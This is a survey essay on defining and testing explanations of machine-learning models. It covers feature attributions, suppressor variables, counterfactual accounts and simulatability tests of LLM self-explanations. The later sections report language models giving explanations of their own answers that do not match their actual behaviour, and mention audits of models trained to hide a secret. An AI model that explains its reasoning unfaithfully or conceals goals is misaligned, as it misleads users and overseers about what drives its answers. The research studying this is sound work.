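The target Y equals a signal Z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. H consists of two normally distributed noise terms, H₁ and H₂. The first feature is X₁ = Z + H₁ and the second is X₂ = H₂. Because X₂ contains only noise, a classifier using it alone would do no better than chance. But if the two noise terms are correlated, X₂ gives a rough estimate of the noise in X₁.

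Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the weights of the best possible classifier, which in this case is linear. If the noise terms have variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c, the weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c × s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. X₂, which is pure noise, therefore gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value than X₁, the only feature that carries the signal. This weighting is correct, since the best classifier is right in about 87% of cases with X₁ alone and about 97% with both features.

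### The statistical association property

What importance should an explanation give to X₂? Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Haufe and colleagues call the corresponding requirement on methods the statistical association property. A method has this property if, whenever it gives feature j a non-zero importance eⱼ,

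eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The method must give zero to any feature that is independent of the target Y, including X₂. It may also give zero to a feature that is associated with Y.

Many popular methods do not. The table shows how they score X₂ with the weights above.

| Method | How it scores a feature | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the output's sensitivity to the feature | −0.71 |
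| LIME | the feature's weight in a linear model fitted around the input | roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition | a share of the output, passed back through the network layer by layer | based on the weight −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | average sensitivity times the change from the baseline | −0.71 × (x₂ − baseline) |
| SHAP, marginal | Shapley value, with missing features drawn regardless of the known ones | −0.71 × x₂ |
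| SHAP, conditional | Shapley value, with missing features drawn from cases that share the known values | generally non-zero, and depends on x₁ too |
| Partial dependence plot | the average output at each value of the feature | a line with slope −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | the extra squared error after removing the feature | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | the extra squared error after shuffling the feature's values among the cases | 0.51 |
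| Counterfactual explanation | the change needed to reach the nearest point where the decision flips | changes x₂ as well as x₁ |

Pixel flipping is the filler test from the earlier discussion of baselines. A method that highlights X₂ would score well on it, so the test is not an independent check.

Some methods do give X₂ a score of zero. The simplest, called the activation pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. The covariance of X₂ with X₁ is about 0.51 and the variance of X₂ is 0.50, so the score for X₂ is 0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.50, which is zero apart from rounding. Methods that average the output over all cases with the same value of X₂ also give it zero. According to Wilming and colleagues, these methods succeed because they account for the correlations in the training data.

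The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* shows the same pattern on small images. Pixels in the two left corners carried information about the class, while noise unrelated to the class affected the two upper corners. A method scored 1 if it separated the informative pixels from the rest, and 0.5 was chance. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost perfect, whereas the activation pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance even gave more weight to the corner with only noise than to the corner with only signal. But the benchmark defines a correct answer by association with the target, so methods meant to show what influences the model lose points. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences the model can be useful for debugging.

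*Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions for image classifiers mostly followed visually striking features, whether these were informative, unrelated to the target or absent from the training data. Attributions that highlight features absent from the training data cannot be identifying features that the model learned to use.

### Methods that define their own problem

Haufe and colleagues blame these failures on a lack of formal problem definitions. Researchers tend to design an algorithm first and then show that its results look useful on selected data. The LIME paper, for example, does not define which features it would be correct to highlight, so there is no independent standard for judging LIME's output. One common axiom requires a method to give a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores, which rules out some bad methods but does not determine the right scores for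 the other features. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what a particular group of users needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method to solve it.

Freiesleben and König also complain that many methods have no clear purpose, but they reject the idea that the methods can be wrong. A simple explanation of a complex model has to leave something out, and in their view the methods "describe the formal aspects they describe". This is true of any correctly computed number. But the bank also tells the applicant that the number measures how important her debt was, and that claim can be false.

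The charge is also too broad. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) sets out a precise problem for Shapley values to solve. It distinguishes the true features of a person or object from the corresponding inputs to the algorithm. An explanation describes how the output changes if we set some inputs by hand and leave the others as they usually are. In this framework the output Y is explicitly "not a property of the external world". This supports a good reply to the suppressor example. The classifier uses X₂, and without it accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%. An explanation of the classifier that gave X₂ zero importance would hide this.

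### Two different things to explain

The December bonus shows why both sides can be right. An applicant has low debt, so the decision depends entirely on her income. She applies in December, when her latest pay is €3,800 including the bonus. The model subtracts €1,000 and rejects her because the remaining €2,800 is too low.

- If a clerk changed the month in her file to June and left the pay at €3,800, the model would approve her.
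- If she had really applied in June, her pay would have been €2,800, and the model would still have rejected her.

"The month made a difference" is true if "the month" refers to the entry in the file, but false if it refers to the time of year. Haufe and colleagues make this point with a simpler example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where the best model adds the two features. In reality, any change in X₂ would produce an opposite change in X₁, so the output would stay the same. They conclude that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The meaning becomes clear once we say whether "X₂" refers to the input or to what the input records.

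So the dispute is about the explanandum. If we want to explain the model's output, X₂ matters, and a method that gives it zero leaves something out. But X₂ on its own carries no information about the target, so a method that highlights it is misleading if we want to explain the target. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also explains the model's predictions, but it does not separate the inputs from the real features, so its calculation would include the effect of December on people's pay.

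Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values on one problem about the model and one about the data. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on data from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal version. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version found more of the 40. The first test measured changes in the model's output and the second measured success at finding the genes that mattered, so the results support choosing a version to suit the explanandum rather than treating either as better in general.

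The choice still arises six years later. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and the predictions, without access to the model, and acknowledges that such attributions can only be true to the data.

People want explanations for various purposes, so a bank could not meet all of them by declaring that its explanations are about the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods by default describe the model, not the world. It lists as a separate kind of error the case where a correct account of the model wrongly implies a cause in the world. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, when the model may only be correcting for a sex difference in the normal level of some marker. The explanation should at least state what it is about, so that she does not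 draw this conclusion.

### Association is not enough either

The statistical association property has a drawback for someone who does want to explain the target. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an example with two independent features, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both features zero importance, even for a model that always predicts the target correctly.

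This is the same relation as E = D xor G, so the property also depends on how the bank sets up its columns. Suppose D and G are independent and evenly split, and the target equals E. If the file has columns for D and G, both may count as unimportant, but if it describes the same people and outcomes with columns for D and E, E may count as important.

Ewald and colleagues separate two questions a doctor might ask about a biomarker: whether it is associated with the disease on its own, and whether it adds information once the other measurements are known. For a suppressor, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. They write that no single importance score can answer both, so a definition needs to specify which question "important" refers to.

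Haufe now argues that looking at features one at a time is insufficient. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 fits either a patient with diabetes who ate nothing or a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Because of this, conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score, which someone could misread as meaning that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

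Martin and Haufe propose calculating what would happen if someone set the other features by hand instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so the method assigns carbohydrates zero. The method can still consider several features together, but the user has to know which variables cause which, and generally cannot determine that from observational data.

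An explainer therefore needs a fourth argument, alongside the model, the input and the reference set, that specifies what the columns and the output stand for. If the explanation is only about the model, this argument can simply state that each column stands for an entry in the file and the output for the model's decision. If the explanation is about repayment, the argument must also describe how the data arise, because the same weights can have different functions. In the suppressor example, the weight of −0.71 cancels noise. If the two features were independent and each carried its own information about the target, the same weight would add a second piece of evidence.

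The distinction matters to an auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be using it to subtract a difference between the sexes from some other feature, which would make its output depend less on sex. The auditor cannot tell which from the weights alone, and needs to know how sex relates to the other features and to job performance.

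## What an explanation says about changed conditions

The third requirement is that an explanation must state or imply what the output would have been if something had been different. Suppose the bank tells the rejected applicant, "Our model rejects everyone with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. That describes you, so it rejected you." Both premises are true and the rejection follows from them, but she cannot tell from this that her income was irrelevant, or that a guarantor would have been enough for approval. The requirement is meant to exclude such answers.

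### Why deriving the output is not enough

The bank's answer resembles what Carl Hempel considered the standard form of a scientific explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, his deductive-nomological model defines an explanation as a valid argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. Two famous counterexamples suggest that this definition is too broad.

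- All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a man who takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with it, much like the high income in the bank's answer.
- We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow. We can just as well derive the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

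It is also doubtful that a trained model contains any laws. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez considers a proposal to treat a neural network's weights as the laws in Hempel's scheme. He objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas the weights are particular facts about one artefact.

Statistical accounts do only somewhat better. Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance model counts a factor as explanatory only if it changes the probability of the outcome. This excludes the pills, because they make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. But statistical relevance is symmetric, so the shadow is as relevant to the pole as the pole is to the shadow. Salmon's model also cannot separate factors that always occur together. If everyone in the bank's records with high debt lived north of the river and everyone else lived south of it, an applicant's address would predict rejection as well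 as debt does. But the bank's model never receives the address, so moving house would not change its decision.

### Answers to what-if questions

James Woodward's manipulationist account, published in 2003, deals with all these cases. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that machine learning should adopt it. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, we give a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, together with the fact that X has the value x. This counts as an explanation if three conditions hold:

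1. G and the statements about X and Y are at least approximately true;
2. according to G, Y takes the value y if an intervention sets X to x;
3. some intervention that changes X to another value x′ would give Y a different value y′, and G gets y′ right.

An intervention on X is a change that can affect Y only through X, as in a well-run randomised experiment. If John Jones stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't get pregnant, so the pills fail the third condition. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the pole. The bank's answer also fails the third condition, because it covers no case in which the decision is different.

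Buijsman adapts the definition to an algorithm b. An explanation of the output b(x₁) is a rule G that is correct, within a chosen error ε, for the actual input and for at least one input with a different output:

G(x₁) = b(x₁) ± ε and G(x₂) = b(x₂) ± ε, where b(x₁) ≠ b(x₂)

Taken literally, this formula allows some rules that explain nothing. If a model scores two applicants at 0.50 and 0.52 and ε is 0.05, the rule "everyone scores 0.51" satisfies it, even though that rule implies that nothing about an applicant affects the score. Requiring the two outputs to differ by more than 2ε would fix this.

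Woodward's third condition also seems too strict for some uses. If a model rejected everybody, no change to the application would alter the output, so under this condition nothing in the application could explain it. But the applicant would want to know that nothing she could have written would have made a difference, and this is information about what would have happened under changed conditions. A definition should accept this answer when it is true.

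### A model as a mathematical object

Woodward was writing about causes, and a model may not have any. The model is a function, and it is a mathematical fact that it returns "reject" for (1, 0, 0). Páez holds that talk of causes inside a neural network is only an analogy, since only numbers pass between its artificial neurons. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but any working computer running the model would return the same answer.

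Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, accepts that models are mathematical objects and that explanations of them are not strictly causal, but argues that outputs still depend on inputs in the way needed to meet the requirement. One worry is that mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, and some philosophers use impossible worlds to make sense of supposing that they were. This seems unnecessary for changed inputs, because the answer to "What would the model have decided if the file had recorded low debt?" is f(1, 1, 0), another value of the same function.

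The direction of explanation is a harder problem. Some methods search for the nearest input that would produce a desired output, so we can also reason backwards from "approve" to "low debt", just as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow. Buijsman answers that a computer running the model must read the input before it produces the output. If someone overwrites the output at the end, changing "reject" to "approve", the input stays the same.

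This works for individual outputs, but not for every fact about models. For example, a theorem shows that three common measures of fairness between groups cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as equal base rates. The theorem explains why so many models violate at least one of the measures, but it does not describe a sequence of computational steps. Buijsman concludes that the direction of such explanations must come from elsewhere. They can still meet the requirement, since the theorem implies that the conflict could disappear if the base rates were equal.

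### Changing the input, the internals or the world

Buijsman also reverses the flagpole case by imagining an algorithm that estimates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows. The shadow's length then explains the output, because entering a longer shadow produces a higher estimate, but it still doesn't explain the height of the pole. The question "What if the shadow had been longer?" could therefore be about the estimate or about the pole itself, and questions about a loan are ambiguous in the same way.

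| What changes | Question about the applicant (1, 0, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The input | What if her file had recorded low debt? | f(1, 1, 0) = approve |
| The internals | What if the step that checks for low debt or a guarantor had returned "yes"? | approve |
| The world | What if she had sold a flat to pay off her debt? | depends on what else the sale changes |

The question about internals assumes that the program first computes "D or G" and then combines the result with income. Another program could compute "I and D" and "I and G" separately and approve if either is true. The two programs agree on all eight rows, so every question about inputs has the same answer for both, but the second has no "D or G" step to change. We can therefore know how a model responds to every input without knowing how it works inside.

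Retraining a model on different data changes its internals all at once. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes how particle physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, and its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using that information, but not how.

Changes in the world cause the most trouble for advice. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "With low debt and everything else the same, you would have got the loan." She pays off the debt by selling a flat that she has been letting, but losing the rent takes her income below the bank's threshold. Her new record is (0, 1, 0), and the model rejects her again. The bank's statement about the input was correct, but it assumed that her income would stay the same.

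To predict the result of the sale, the bank would have to know how her debt and income are connected, and the function f contains no such information. Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of a model can still help scientists explain the world, but only as part of a research process that tests them like other scientific explanations.

### What feature attributions leave open

We can answer few questions from a feature attribution, even when they concern only the inputs. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), the applicant's Shapley values were 0 for income and −1/2 each for debt and the guarantor. These sum to −1, so we can infer that the model approves the baseline. But changing her debt alone would turn the rejection into an approval, and we cannot infer this from the −1/2 for debt. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), every feature's value was 0, although changing either of two features alone would have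 led to approval.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output for x minus the average output over the baseline, φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then the attribution of feature j is what it would be for fⱼ alone.

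Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must include models that behave near x in each of the ways we want to tell apart and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

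A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models where the output rises as described, that the user answers "rises". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "falls" over all models where it falls as described. The theorem states that

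specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves 1.

For example, two models score applicants by monthly income alone, interpolating linearly between the incomes in the table. The applicant earns €3,000, and the baseline is one person who earns €1,000.

| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
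| €2,500 | 40 | 60 |
| €3,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| €3,500 | 60 | 40 |
| **Attribution of income** | **0** | **0** |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 50 − 50 = 0 for both models. But a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. If a user who sees a zero answers "falls" with probability p, the user is right about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p, which add up to 1. We can also produce any other attribution without changing the scores between €2,500 and €3,500. For example, lowering the baseline's score from 50 to 20 raises the attribution to 30. The proof does the same for models with many features by adding up one-feature functions, which linearity lets us adjust separately.

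Any summary of a model loses information, so we should expect some different models to share an attribution. The theorem is stronger because it produces such a pair for any local difference the user wants to detect. As a practical example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival, which doesn't follow without further evidence about the model.

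Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this worst case also arises in models trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to chance.

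The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem also doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold.

The most general way to find out how a model behaves under changed conditions is to run it on changed inputs. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten features jointly affect the output. This test detects a small effect with over 90% probability and never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but answering the applicant's question about her debt takes only one run.

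Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later proved, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model and therefore isn't stable. In their credit example, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature in about half of the retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

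Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Doing so shows what the training procedure tends to produce. But one model rejected the applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

### One change or a rule

If running the model on one changed input answers the applicant's question, an explanation might need nothing more. Wachter and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2018, in which an explanation gives the actual values and output, plus one set of changed values and the resulting output. Buijsman objects that a single counterfactual explains only if it suggests a wider rule. "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" explains the break because we know that glass breaks when a ball hits it above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" can also be true, since the ball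 would have dropped before reaching the window, but it is baffling to someone who doesn't know the physics.

People may also infer the wrong rule. Buijsman discusses the output of a method called LORE, in which a model denies a loan to someone with an income of 800 but would grant it above 900. The output doesn't show whether the model would grant the loan at 850.

In the loan case, the single counterfactual about low debt cut the possible decision tables from 128 to 64. The rule "with a high income, you need either low debt or a guarantor" determines the outcome in all four high-income rows and leaves 16 possible tables. But if the applicant can easily pay off the debt without affecting anything else, the single counterfactual is all she needs. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people act, a reasonable purpose that demands less than understanding the model.

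Buijsman offers a measure of explanatory depth, based on work by Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward. One explanation is deeper than another if it correctly answers more what-if questions. Both accuracy and breadth add to depth, and breadth can extend to other models. For example, one classifier recognised a fish called a tench by the fingers of the anglers holding it, because most training photos of the fish also showed fingers. The broader explanation, that models pick up such accidental correlations, also accounts for errors in many other systems.

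Depth also depends on the choice of terms. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is better than "because the light was scarlet", since it also covers other shades. But "because the light was red, or there was food, or something tickled its chin" is worse, even though it covers more cases. Buijsman therefore wants terms to be abstract but to leave out alternatives that play no part in the case being explained. An applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor was approved because of the low debt, and the explanation need not mention guarantors. The rejected applicant needs to hear about both debt and guarantors, because either low debt or a guarantor would have changed the decision.

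When these two aims conflict, Buijsman puts leaving out irrelevant alternatives ahead of abstractness. He doesn't rank breadth and accuracy in this way. He suggests that a small decision tree might explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one, but doesn't say how much accuracy we should give up.

His minimum condition also admits rules that would mislead the applicant. "Approve if income is high and debt is low" correctly predicts her rejection and correctly implies that low debt would have changed it, so it meets the condition. But it also wrongly implies that a guarantor would not have helped. Stating the range of changes that a rule covers would fix this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a scientific example of such a range: Hooke's law correctly relates a spring's extension to its force until someone stretches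 the spring too far. If the bank limits its rule to applicants without a guarantor, the rule is correct in all four cases it covers. A definition should require the bank to state that limit, and should count any error within it against the explanation.

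## How an explanation can be tested

The fourth requirement is that a definition must come with a procedure that can show that an explanation is wrong, because an error counts against an explanation only if somebody can find it. How demanding this requirement is depends on the resources the procedure needs and who can run it.

An explanation can be tested only if some possible observation would conflict with it. "Your application did not fit our risk profile" fails this standard, because the bank could write it after any rejection. "The model approves if income is high and debt is low" meets it, because the model also approves an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor. Feature attributions are harder to contradict. Anyone with access to the model can recalculate the applicant's −1/2 for debt to check the arithmetic, but no single decision by the model could contradict that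 number, except the decision on the baseline (1, 1, 1).

Finding the conflicting observation must also be practical. An auditor can check a rule on all eight rows of the loan table, but not on the billion rows of a model with 30 yes/no features. Random checks work well instead if errors are common. If a rule is wrong for 1% of applicants, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. About three million checks are needed for the same chance if the rule is wrong for one applicant in a million.

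Somebody other than the explainer should be able to test an explanation. The bank can test its explanation only on cases where it works, and the applicant can't run the model. An outside auditor needs permission to run the model, and should choose the test cases after the bank has committed to an explanation.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. The test works like an exam. The observer sees an input, the model's output and a changed input, and predicts the output for the changed input. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

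ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the observer, x the original input, y the model's output, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. Testers need the first prediction because an observer may do well without any explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two results into a single score. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

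(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A score of 1 means the explanation corrected all the observer's mistakes, 0 means it made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means it reduced accuracy.

Suppose an observer knows that the model rejected the applicant (1, 0, 0) and assumes it will reject everyone else. The observer then reads the half-true rule "approve if income is high and debt is low". The score depends on which cases the tester asks about.

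| Changed cases in the test | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the debt changes | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantor changes | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Any one feature changes | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/2 |
| All seven other rows | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2/3 |

The rule is the same in every row, so a test needs a reference set, just as an explanation does. A bank that was free to choose the set could pick one on which this rule gets a perfect score.

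Mayne and colleagues describe several bad ways to choose the changed cases. Changing one feature at a time misses effects that depend on two features together. Inserting random words tends to produce inputs that nobody would write. Cases that are too different from the original test the observer's general knowledge instead of the explanation. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the tester then asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

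### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write explanations of their own answers. These explanations often sound convincing but need not match what produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 such models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains between 11% and 37%.

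The averages don't show that for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle.

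A prediction can fail even when the explanation is good, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%. Randomness in the model's answers therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, and they may be right, since it was consistent across all five model families. But the other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the observers learned did not depend on self-knowledge.

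*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the same kind of before-and-after test with human users as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would change the model's output, so an even simpler way to test it is to give the model the changed input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten models. The researchers asked each model to edit a text slightly so that its own classification would flip, then gave it the edited text to classify. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the models were asked to name the key evidence before editing, their edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important,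 but flipped the classification less often. Judging an explanation by whether it resembles human reasoning can therefore favour the less accurate one.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Testers often don't know what caused a model's answer, so many of them introduce a possible cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes, the hint affected it, and a correct explanation should mention the hint.

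In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used such comparisons to train a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. With planted hints, the second model's score rose by 35 points. With more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or replacing "most" with "least", it rose by only 2 points.

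The difference between the two figures is large, though they are not directly comparable. The first combines the share of hint-driven answers that the second model correctly flagged with the share of other answers that it correctly did not flag, while the second is accuracy. With a hint, there is only one thing to report, and the training included reasoning that had been rewritten to state that the hint influenced the answer. The improvement did not extend to hints against an answer rather than for it. Good results with planted hints are therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its answers in general.

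### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated four-step procedure for testing explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
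2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer, which then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

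In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

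The agent's other experiments ruled out some alternative explanations. Gemma made the mistake just as often when it was given the function without the rest of the script. The error rate was about 57% when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower". With the original names, a comment explaining what the parameters did only reduced the error rate to 73%. The agent concluded that names suggesting the limits of a range caused the mistake.

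Because many of these conclusions are probably incomplete or partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues use only the experimental results to decide which claims are true. Each claim in their test states that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out edits with effects in between. The false claims are not easy to spot, because each comes from a hypothesis that the agent had considered worth testing.

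They then used the claims to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the values its internal units take while it processes text.

- Activation oracles are models that answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of a given activation.
- Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a small number of features, each with a label.

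The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma and for repeats with two other observers. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

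| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools made Opus more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Without them, it judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones correctly, so there was room for improvement. More queries did not help, and neither did automated searches for better instructions for using the tools. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues had helped to develop two of the three tools, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

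The observer did use the tools, which changed its verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, because the descriptions mostly led it to conclude that an edit would have no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

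In one example, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus had wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

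These tools had been useful in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret and asked an auditor to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves traces in the activations that stand out because they correspond to nothing in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the observer can read without the tools.

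### What the CHIVE result covers

The test excludes tools that intervene in the model, because an observer who could edit the prompt or overwrite activations could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The exclusion is fair to the three tools, but it leaves out methods that many researchers consider better evidence about causes. It also means that nobody knows the best possible score, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the model.

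The cases were also selected. Filters removed claims that had a vague mechanism, that another agent could not reproduce, or whose edit changed several things at once, which reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 to 1,294. The tools didn't help on the full set either, so the filters did not produce the result. But even the full set contains only behaviour that some edit to the prompt might explain, so it would rarely include behaviour that depends on many small influences.

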